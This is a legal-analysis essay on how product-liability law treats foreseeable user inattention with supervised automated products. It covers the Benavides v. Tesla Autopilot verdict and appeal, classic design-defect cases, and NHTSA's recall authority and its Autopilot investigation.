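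The court's answer to the claim that the machine worked as intended also applies to supervised products. If working as intended were a complete defence, a designer who left out safety features would escape liability, while one who added a feature that then failed would not. A carmaker could avoid liability by leaving out driver monitoring. *Uloth* remains in use. Go Syfert's *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, an automated citation list, includes a 2026 federal appeals decision that relies on the case.

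The Third Restatement bases an illustration to comment l on Uloth's accident. Comment l sets out the current rule on warnings and design. When a safer design is reasonable, "adoption of the safer design is required over a warning" that would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Users may not receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may not be motivated enough to follow it. Warnings are therefore not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". But if no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

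The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a tyre in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). The label showed a worker thrown into the air by an exploding tyre, and told users never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it. Roberto Martinez did both. He thought the rim was 16 inches because a 16-inch tyre had just come off it. His lawyers did not dispute the warning, but argued that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds the tyre to the rim, would have prevented the explosion, and that competitors were using one by the early 1980s. The court upheld the verdict for Martinez by five votes to four. One of Goodrich's engineers had agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

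A warning still counts, but only to the extent that it reduces risk. In the earlier worked example, better driver monitoring was worth its $15 million cost if drivers missed more than 3% of the car's errors. Suppose they would miss 10% with no warning. If a warning cuts that rate to 2%, better monitoring would save only $10 million, and the car is not defective without it. If the warning cuts the rate only to 6%, better monitoring would save $30 million, and the car is defective without it. The court therefore needs evidence of what drivers do after reading the warning, even if the wording is clear.

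Sometimes a warning fails to inform the user. In a pretrial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the Florida crash, the judge noted that a warning can be defective because of "its location and the manner in which the warning was conveyed". But a user who ignored clear instructions may struggle to win a claim that others were missing. In *General Motors Corp. v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a Texas case, victims' families blamed a fatal crash on poor warnings against overloading a truck. The court reversed a judgment against the manufacturer because the crash would not have happened if people had followed the instructions it did give. Such a claimant has a better chance of winning by arguing that the design was defective.

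### Inattention as the danger to guard against

In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), Justice Proctor of the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of an operator injured by his own slip. John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high-school student who worked nights in a factory, had been using an unfamiliar punch press for 40 minutes. He had repeated the same steps about 270 times, placing a metal disc by hand and then pressing a pedal. When one disc was out of place, he reached back to straighten it just as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

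An expert testified that the press should have had two widely spaced buttons, so that it would run only with both of the operator's hands away from the ram. Manufacturers generally fitted such buttons to larger presses. Havir argued that buyers customarily installed the guards and that state law required factory owners to have them. The court held that a maker can't leave such a critical matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser", and sent the case back for trial. It also barred Havir from blaming Bexiga, because his slip was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against".

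This is the main weakness in the maker's defence. Like the superseding-cause argument, the defence is hard to sustain if the design was supposed to cope with inattention. Bexiga's job, like that of many overseers, also involved hundreds of uneventful repetitions, which make a lapse more likely. A developer who has already approved dozens of harmless commands that afternoon is in much the same position. In one respect the maker of a supervised product has a weaker case than Havir, because Bexiga set the ram in motion himself, whereas an inattentive driver only fails to stop something the car started.

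A driver-monitoring alarm is closer to a well-timed warning than to a guard like two-hand buttons. The buttons protect an operator who is thinking about something else, while the alarm only prompts the driver to start paying attention again. A car that slows down when its driver looks away, or a coding agent that has no access to the production database, gives people more protection that doesn't depend on the overseer.

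Newer cases also favour safeguards that don't depend on the user. The law firm Severson describes the case of a worker who fell from a scissor lift after failing to fasten the chain across its entrance. A jury could still blame the lack of a self-closing gate, which the manufacturer offered on another design. Iowa State University's *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc* summarises a 2011 appeals court decision that upheld a verdict for a user injured by a table saw. In 2000, an expert had shown the defendant a blade that retracts when it touches flesh.

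One federal appeals court was less willing than the *Bexiga* court to excuse the operator. In another punch-press case, *494 F.2d 367*, it ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered the operator's own fault. That seems the better approach where comparative fault applies, since a jury can then reduce the award for the operator's carelessness without relieving the maker of all liability.

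The European Union's new product liability directive takes a similar view of inattention. Under recital 31 of its preamble, which helps courts interpret the binding articles, warnings are not enough "to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect (Council of the EU, 2024). Reasonably foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the recital gives the example of a machine operator whose attention lapses, which describes Bexiga's accident well.

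It is less clear how this applies to a driver looking at a phone. Under recital 46, which explains when courts should presume a defect, foreseeable use includes what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Holding a phone while driving is predictable but generally illegal in Europe, so a carmaker could argue that it falls outside this description. A claimant would answer that recital 31 deals directly with lapses of concentration and does not require them to be lawful. Ordinary daydreaming would be an easier case for the claimant.

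### The case for the makers

Manufacturers can fairly argue that foreseeable carelessness is not enough to prove a defect, since by that standard every kitchen knife would be defective. A jury instruction in *Acord v. General Motors Corp* stated that "a manufacturer is not an insurer of the product he designs", and that a design need not be perfect or accident-proof. The plaintiffs objected to the instruction as a comment on the evidence, but the principle is sound.

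The law-review article *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) reproduces the Third Restatement's illustration of this limit. A 21-year-old dives into a four-foot-deep pool with large "do not dive" warnings. Her hands slide apart on the slippery vinyl bottom and she hits her head. Although people will foreseeably dive into pools, she fails to prove a design defect because all the experts agree that no less slippery liner was feasible.

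Makers also generally have no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or widely known. Such warnings add little safety and may lead people to ignore the warnings that matter. This rule limits claims about warnings much more than claims about design. A carmaker need not tell drivers that it is dangerous to sleep at the wheel, but a jury can still ask why the car kept going with a sleeping driver. Courts in Massachusetts and Texas have held that a product's design can be defective even when the danger is obvious.

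Hecht's dissent in the tyre case is a more serious challenge. He accepted comment l, including its statement that warnings do not replace safe design, but argued that the redesigned product should be compared with the existing product together with its warning. Only one other person had claimed an injury from mounting a tyre with such a label on a 16.5-inch wheel, though manufacturers had made more than thirty million of those wheels. The stronger bead would only have raised the pressure at which a mismatched tyre exploded. Hecht also distinguished a worker who slips into a compactor from someone who deliberately puts a hand in after a clear warning. He quoted the argument that it is unfair for careful users to pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

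Ausness, in the Arkansas Law Review, lists consumer choice and personal autonomy among the interests that may sometimes outweigh safety. An attentive driver may reasonably resent a car's repeated warnings, and a developer may prefer an agent that asks for permission less often.

Some American law favors makers even more. Ross lists Arizona, New Jersey, North Carolina and Indiana as having statutes that protect them when users ignore warnings. In 2023, an Indiana appeals court held that cutting an empty chemical drum with a flame, against the instructions on its label, was misuse as a matter of law. The reasoning is hard to accept as a general rule, because Indiana's statute covers misuse that the seller did not reasonably expect, and sellers know that people ignore labels. Ross, who writes from the manufacturers' side, asks whether that is foreseeable and answers, "Of course it is." Even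 in Texas, courts can overturn jury verdicts. The Texas Supreme Court later threw out a verdict over a lift because it found no evidence that the lift was unreasonably dangerous.

Hecht's argument is strongest when a warning requires one easy act of care and few people ignore it, as with "Do not lean over the tyre." The warning "Watch the road at all times" requires continuous attention from someone with almost nothing to do, and the maker has no comparable record showing that people manage it.

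### Distraction, habit and defeated safeguards

Suppose a driver turns to look at a crying child for two seconds, and the car drifts out of its lane and hits someone. This is the kind of momentary inadvertence at issue in *Uloth*, and a warning in the manual does little to help the maker. The victim still has to show that a better design was possible. More reliable lane-keeping might have prevented the crash, but an alarm that sounds after three seconds would not have. If no reasonable design change would have helped, the case resembles the swimming pool case, and the maker should win.

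Suppose the cabin camera has recorded forty alerts for the same driver in a month, and the system still switches on every morning. The maker can hardly call the next lapse unexpected. Similar records counted against Goodrich. Trade association minutes from 1972 mentioned mismatched tyres and broken beads, and in a 1976 test request Goodrich gave the purpose as producing evidence for lawsuits over broken beads. A feature that locks the driver out of the system for a week might cost very little to add, so leaving it out is hard to defend.

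The same log also counts against the driver, since each alert warned about that driver's own conduct. An injured driver might therefore prove a defect and still lose much of the award. Stopping such logging would not help the maker much, because courts consider what it should have expected as well as what it knew. In states that judge a design as of the date of sale, the log is stronger evidence in cases about cars sold after it was recorded, but the claimant can still argue that the maker should have included a lockout from the start.

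The maker's position is strongest when a driver deliberately defeats a safeguard, for example by covering the camera to sleep. Even then, the driver's reason matters. In Cepeda v. Cumberland (1978), the lower court had held that a manufacturer was "entitled to expect normal use" of a machine with its guard on. According to PastPaperHero's study notes, *Cepeda v. Cumberland Eng'g Co*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey took the broader view that if normal operation means taking the guard off often, people will foreseeably run the machine without it, and the maker may need to fit an interlock that prevents this.

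Wear can have the same effect. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, the owner of a tractor-driven digger had removed its plastic safety shield after years of use damaged the shield beyond repair. The machine later caught a young woman and dragged her into its rotating driveline. The distributor and seller argued that the owner had substantially modified the machine, but they lost their appeal in New York's highest court.

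If a car's alarm goes off every few minutes while the driver is watching the road, some drivers will cover the camera, and the maker should expect it. A driver who buys a gadget to fool the car and then goes to sleep is more like the person in Hecht's example who deliberately reaches into a compactor. The maker may well foresee this too, especially if such gadgets are on sale, but no reasonable design can stop everyone who is determined to get round it. That argument is weaker if a simple software check would have detected the gadget. European courts would probably be less sympathetic to the driver, since sleeping behind a covered camera is hard to describe as "not unreasonable under the circumstances".

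## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury decides on a supervised driving system

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for the Florida crash. The case is a good test of the rules on design defects and foreseeable misuse because the car had logged what its driver did that night and in the three months before.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S for a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo that he made two or three times a week. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), on 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on a mostly unlit two-lane road, approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on roads like this one. McGee had pressed the accelerator to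 reach 62 mph, which overrode that limit but left the automatic steering on.

Just over a minute before the impact, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while the driver held the accelerator down. He then dropped his phone. While he reached for it, the car detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, while he was looking at the floor. The Model S hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

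McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph.

Autopilot warned McGee when it could not detect his hands on the wheel. After three warnings, it locked him out for the rest of the trip unless he pulled over and put the car in park and then back into drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. He had 23 of these lockouts in three months, about one per commute. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout when he hit the Tahoe. Tesla recorded all of this but did not give him any training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

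### The alleged design defects

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, relied mainly on two expert witnesses: Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems.

One complaint was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road. The road was outside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which Tesla had designed it. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the automatic steering was for "highways and limited-access roads" and told drivers not to use it where there might be pedestrians. The plaintiffs proposed geofencing, in which the car checks its location and prevents the system from being switched on outside that domain. Moore pointed out that the car could already identify the class of road it was on and restrict its speed based on that. Tesla also already limited when drivers could use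 the automatic steering, blocking it if a door was open or a seatbelt was undone.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) answered that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. Cadillac had designed its system for hands-free driving, whereas Tesla expected drivers to hold the wheel. SAE's guidance left drivers to decide when and where to use Level 2 systems. Tesla also argued that a geofence would have added little because its system followed lane markings through cameras and did not depend on maps. These are good points about industry practice, but they are less convincing about what was reasonable for Tesla, which had itself written down where drivers should not use the system.

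The plaintiffs also criticized the driver monitoring. The car measured attention by torque, the slight turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, so the car detected no inattention to warn him about. Tesla argued that a slow warning therefore could not have mattered. The plaintiffs replied that relying on torque was the problem, because a driver can hold the wheel while searching the floor. Cummings favoured a camera that watches the driver's face, and Moore proposed that each lockout should last a week.

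By Tesla's count, only four cars had such cameras in 2019, so an ordinary buyer would not have expected one. The argument for a longer lockout is harder for Tesla to answer, since the change apparently needed no new hardware. Moore reasoned that if the lockout earlier in the same drive had lasted longer, Autopilot would have stayed off for the rest of the drive, or, failing that, McGee would have driven more carefully to avoid losing a feature he used for 84–91% of his driving time. Tesla objected that a one-week rule would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could say whether one would have been in force that night.

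The judge, Beth Bloom, found this objection persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She agreed with Tesla that Moore's "empirical study" of longer lockouts, a set of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, could hardly be called one. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension itself. Moore's proposal does have a gap, because McGee could have avoided every lockout by resting one hand on the wheel, as he did in those last 20 seconds, and still looked for his phone. A camera would have been more likely to detect that.

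The remaining complaint was that the car detected the obstacles but did not respond. Cummings found from the car's video that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. At 62 mph, it would reach the sign in a little over two seconds, and the Tahoe was beyond the sign. Moore testified that an alarm or braking at the moment of detection would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact speed.

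Tesla replied that its emergency braking and collision warning, like those of other makers, reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It said that if cars braked for objects outside their lane, they would sometimes brake for nothing and might be hit from behind. Tesla also said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. Its expert ran night-time tests on 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo models, and Tesla argued that no car of that year could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The plaintiffs' experts could not name one that would have. Of the three complaints, the one about emergency braking and collision warning would probably have done worst under a strict risk-utility test.

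### Tesla's marketing and what consumers expect

The plaintiffs did not have to pass that test, because Florida is one of the states where consumer expectations alone can prove a design defect. Tesla's publicity therefore became important evidence.

In 2016 Tesla released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That September its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a Tesla's radar would react to anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car would most likely brake to a complete stop if the automatic steering was on. In 2017 he predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars. Shortly before the crash, he said that the system would need to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

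Tesla complained after the trial that the plaintiffs had used remarks about future cars to distract the jury from what was possible in 2019. That complaint is fair for the remark about sleeping, but much less so for the one about braking, which concerned the radar in Tesla's cars at the time and described almost exactly what McGee's car failed to do.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that this was irrelevant to whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, because that question concerns a reasonable person, not McGee. But it dismissed a separate negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had never relied on anything Tesla told them.

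Tesla makes a similar argument against its customers. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, it wants a federal appeals court to break up classes of buyers who accuse it of false promises about self-driving, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the statement. The same kind of advertising may therefore help a pedestrian suing over a defect more than a customer suing over the advertising itself.

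There was less direct evidence of what drivers believed. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. Cummings cited this as a sign of confusion, but the ordinary consumer is presumably among the other 93%. McGee, too, knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he had to watch for them himself. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed that it would stop for a parked car.

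That combination of beliefs helped keep the claim about warnings in the case. Tesla argued it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that inattentive driving is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. A driver can accept full responsibility for the car and still expect it to help in an emergency, and telling him again that he is responsible will not correct that expectation.

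The messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as closer to instructions than to warnings. The owner's manual repeatedly mentioned death, but McGee had never read it, which would normally have ended a claim about its warnings. The claim survived because the plaintiffs said the manual, which drivers read on the car's touchscreen, was too hard to access.

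### The concessions and the question of cause

The plaintiffs or their experts conceded a good deal before the trial:

- An attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.
- In the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it.
- McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers run that stop sign without it.
- Geofencing would not have stopped him from accelerating.
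- No specific study showed that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

Tesla argued that McGee was therefore the sole cause of the crash and that the case should not reach a jury. Bloom rejected this on 26 June 2025. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for them. Florida law required the plaintiffs to show that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in causing the injuries. The defect did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

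Bloom reasoned that the experts' evidence supported the view that Autopilot's design made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. In her view, letting people use it outside its operational design domain, without training, made them more likely to rely on it where Tesla knew it would probably fail. If Tesla had removed or reduced these foreseeable dangers, McGee would probably have been paying more attention and been better prepared to avoid the crash. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but that did not make him solely responsible for the collision, especially since he had expected Autopilot to prevent it. Bloom accepted that no design could guarantee that he would have left his phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would have.

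The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a different design would have made McGee more attentive. His log contained a warning about every 10 miles, but the car gave these warnings only while Autopilot was on, so the log can't show how attentive he was without it. The claim rests instead on the experts' general knowledge and the common-sense view that someone steering by hand at 62 mph on a dark road would probably hesitate before reaching for the floor. Jurors are allowed to draw that kind of inference, but they could reasonably have refused to.

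Bloom rejected the manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. They had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but she would not let the claim proceed just because the technology was new and complex.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the rest for Benavides Leon's death. Under Florida's version of comparative fault, Tesla pays only its own share:

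$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The other $86.43 million is McGee's share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. It awarded these against Tesla alone, so the percentages did not reduce them. Tesla's total is $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million, and more than four-fifths of that is punitive damages.

The jury rejected Tesla's argument that a driver who admits to not looking must be the only legal cause of the crash. The verdict concerns one 2019 car under Florida law and does not bind other courts, so it does not establish that Level 2 systems in general are defective. Another carmaker can't tell from the percentages of fault whether the jurors objected to the missing geofence, the monitoring, the lack of braking or the warnings, and therefore can't tell what to change. The jury also did not have to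 decide whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs had to prove much more than a defect. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car design cases the courts require a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom had let the jury decide the question because federal crash investigators had urged carmakers to confine such systems to suitable conditions, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done so and chose not to.

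### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The parties were still submitting written arguments in July 2026.

In the trial court, Tesla argued that the verdict should be overturned because its car met or exceeded the industry standards of 2019, the experts were speculating, and McGee overrode the safety features with his foot. Under a Florida statute, juries are to judge a design by the state of the art when it was made. Tesla also asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should not have heard about Musk's statements, other crashes or Tesla's handling of the car's data. Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla did not withhold or destroy data in bad faith.

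*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by groups representing insurers and technology companies, adds an argument about incentives. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing, a driver-facing camera and braking for objects outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, and the Chamber warns that companies will respond to this "innovation tax" by abandoning features that save lives.

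This objection is weaker for Autopilot than it would be for a seatbelt. Tesla's owner's manual described Autopilot's cruise control as a feature for "driving comfort and convenience" and told drivers that it was not a system for avoiding collisions. A feature that takes over part of the driving also changes what the driver does, which a seatbelt mostly does not. It seems reasonable to ask a company that sells such a feature to deal with the inattention it encourages. The Chamber's argument about hindsight is stronger. Jurors in 2025 had spent years around cars with better sensors, and may have found it hard to remember how little a 2019 car could do.

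In response to the main arguments about liability in the trial court, the plaintiffs argued that makers have a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness. They said McGee's conduct could relieve Tesla of all liability only if it was extraordinary or bizarre, and that reaching for a dropped phone was neither. They also denied demanding a perfect car, since their experts had said only that Tesla could easily have made a far less deadly one.

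The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla. On 9 July they asked the court either to throw out the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. They too argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. A bill in Florida's senate to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March.

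Florida law caps most punitive awards at three times the compensatory damages, and much of the money depends on whether that means the full damages or only Tesla's share. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and does not reduce the award. Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would use Tesla's share. The Chamber cites a 2023 decision in which Florida's supreme court compared a punitive award with only the defendant's half of the losses. It also points out that under Bloom's method, a company 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues separately that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation.

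| Possible outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| State cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Constitution limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | Nothing | $42.57 million |
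| Tesla not liable | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Tesla also wants the total damages reduced before its share is calculated. The jury awarded Angulo $70 million, although the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. Tesla says the plaintiffs' combined losses were at most $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

The best argument for removing the punitive damages may be *Tesla v. Banner*, which concerned another Autopilot crash in Florida. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because that case was at an earlier stage, with no evidence in the record about what Tesla knew or what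 other makers could already do. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts that distinction, a maker's exposure to punitive damages will depend heavily on how much of its internal evidence victims can obtain.

### When the injured person was in the Tesla

Benavides Leon and Angulo had no part in supervising the car. Tesla has done better at trial against people who were inside its cars. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, a driver whose Model S had hit a median with Autopilot on. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, found no manufacturing defect in Micah Lee's Model 3, which had left a highway and hit a tree, killing Lee and seriously injuring two passengers.

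Three trials in two states, with different evidence, are too few to show whether juries tend to blame drivers and protect bystanders. Hsu's case fits that pattern, since Tesla had told her to watch the road. The Riverside case fits it badly, because the passengers had no duty to supervise anything and still lost. In that case, Tesla also disputed that Autopilot was on, and the jury's finding was about a manufacturing defect, the kind of claim that Bloom dismissed for lack of evidence.

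The law treats an injured driver differently. If McGee had been the victim and the jury had assigned the same percentages of fault, he could have recovered 33% of his losses under the Florida rule that applied in 2019. Florida changed that rule in March 2023, and a claimant who is more than half at fault now generally recovers nothing.

Other cases ended before a jury could decide. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot. Federal investigators had concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The terms are confidential. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A settlement involves no finding about a defect, and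 a company may pay because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the risk of another award like the one in Florida.

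## When regulators treat human inattention as a vehicle defect

A settlement ends one family's claim but leaves the same software running in every other car. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make a carmaker fix every car of a model, even before anyone has sued over it. In 2023, one of its investigations led Tesla to recall about two million cars because their controls did too little to keep drivers attentive.

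### Unreasonable risk across a fleet

Under the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". This definition is circular, so recalls depend mostly on a second one, of motor vehicle safety. A defect leads to a recall only if it is a safety defect, meaning that it relates to protecting the public from "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of a vehicle, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

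NHTSA can act without an injured claimant, and it does not have to prove what caused a particular crash or divide the fault. Once there is a safety defect, the maker must tell owners and fix their cars for free. This process does not compensate anyone, and an injured person who sues must still meet the state's test for a defect. If the maker refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can order a recall. The maker can challenge that order in federal court, where the government must prove its case from the beginning.

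Few disputes get that far. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation, which Carrier Management (2025) describes as the first step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA may then upgrade the evaluation to a deeper engineering analysis.

NHTSA considers the severity of crashes as well as their number. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature that lets Tesla owners move a parked car with a phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes, mainly at low speed, and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). A month earlier it had upgraded an investigation of FSD based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. Closing an investigation also doesn't rule out a defect. When NHTSA ended an investigation of Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, it cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but added that this was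 not a finding that the cars were free of safety defects.

### Overloaded trucks and broken steering arms

Carmakers blamed owners for safety defects long before driver assistance existed. The leading case is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a federal appeals ruling from the D.C. Circuit that lawyers call *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had sold trucks whose three-piece wheels sometimes broke apart. It argued that owners had overloaded the trucks with heavy campers, and that the wheels were suitable for any load within the limits in the owner's manual.

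According to a memo from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, the government built its case on 2,361 unverified reports of wheel failures that GM handed over and sworn statements that the agency collected from 160 owners. A statistician then predicted that 700 owners would, if asked, swear to about 1,500 failures. GM's own letters also hurt its case. The trial court's ruling, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, quotes one from May 1969 in which GM warned owners of "a serious safety risk" under heavy loads and gave an over-the-cab camper as its example. Because GM had described this misuse to its customers, it could not easily call it unforeseeable.

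The appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, which includes owner abuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary aging and wear don't count. A significant number is one that is more than trivial, judged by the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government did not have to show why the wheels broke. GM could still defend itself by proving that the overloading was not reasonably foreseeable, and the court sent the case back to give GM that opportunity.

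*Wheels* settled what a defect is, and the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, dealt with when a defect relates to safety. A pitman arm is part of the steering, and the trial court (D.D.C. 1974) recorded the agency's description of those on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs as subject to "sudden and catastrophic failure". GM replied that the arms mostly broke at parking speeds, so hardly anyone got hurt. The majority thought the risk was plain enough for the government to win without a trial, although a separate opinion would have ordered one. Regulators therefore don't need to wait for many injuries when a driver can suddenly lose control.

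Regulators who treat driver inattention as a defect have no broken part to show a judge, which makes their case look more like one the government lost. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), NHTSA alleged that rear brakes locked too early and caused skids. The court contrasted NHTSA's circumstantial evidence with the earlier cases, where "the record abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms". Driver inattention, like skidding, can have many causes besides a defect.

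In September 2016, NHTSA said in an enforcement bulletin that a driver-assistance system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver has to take over again. The bulletin isn't binding law, but it applies the reasoning of *Wheels* to attention, treating a driver's phone use as foreseeable in the way that case treated overloading a truck with a camper.

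### What 956 crashes showed about Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of other incidents, and upgraded the file to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the following June. It reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set 489 of them aside, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. That left 467:

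- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while turning the wheel. Cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the times:

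| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 135 crashes, the car's data also showed what the driver did. In 82% of them, the driver didn't brake until less than a second before impact, if at all. In 78%, the driver didn't steer until less than a second before impact, if at all.

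Tesla's lawyers could show that table to a jury as proof that the drivers were to blame. They made a similar argument in *Benavides v. Tesla* about a driver who would have had a clear view for 11 seconds. NHTSA treated the long viewing times as evidence against the car, because the drivers in the table had satisfied Tesla's monitoring and crashed anyway. One driver who fails to notice a truck for ten seconds is careless, but if this happens repeatedly in cars that have registered the driver as engaged, the monitoring is probably measuring something other than attention.

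A comparison with other makers' Level 2 systems supported this view. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. If a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then turned off its steering, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Drivers who learn that Autopilot does this have a reason to stop helping it steer. NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

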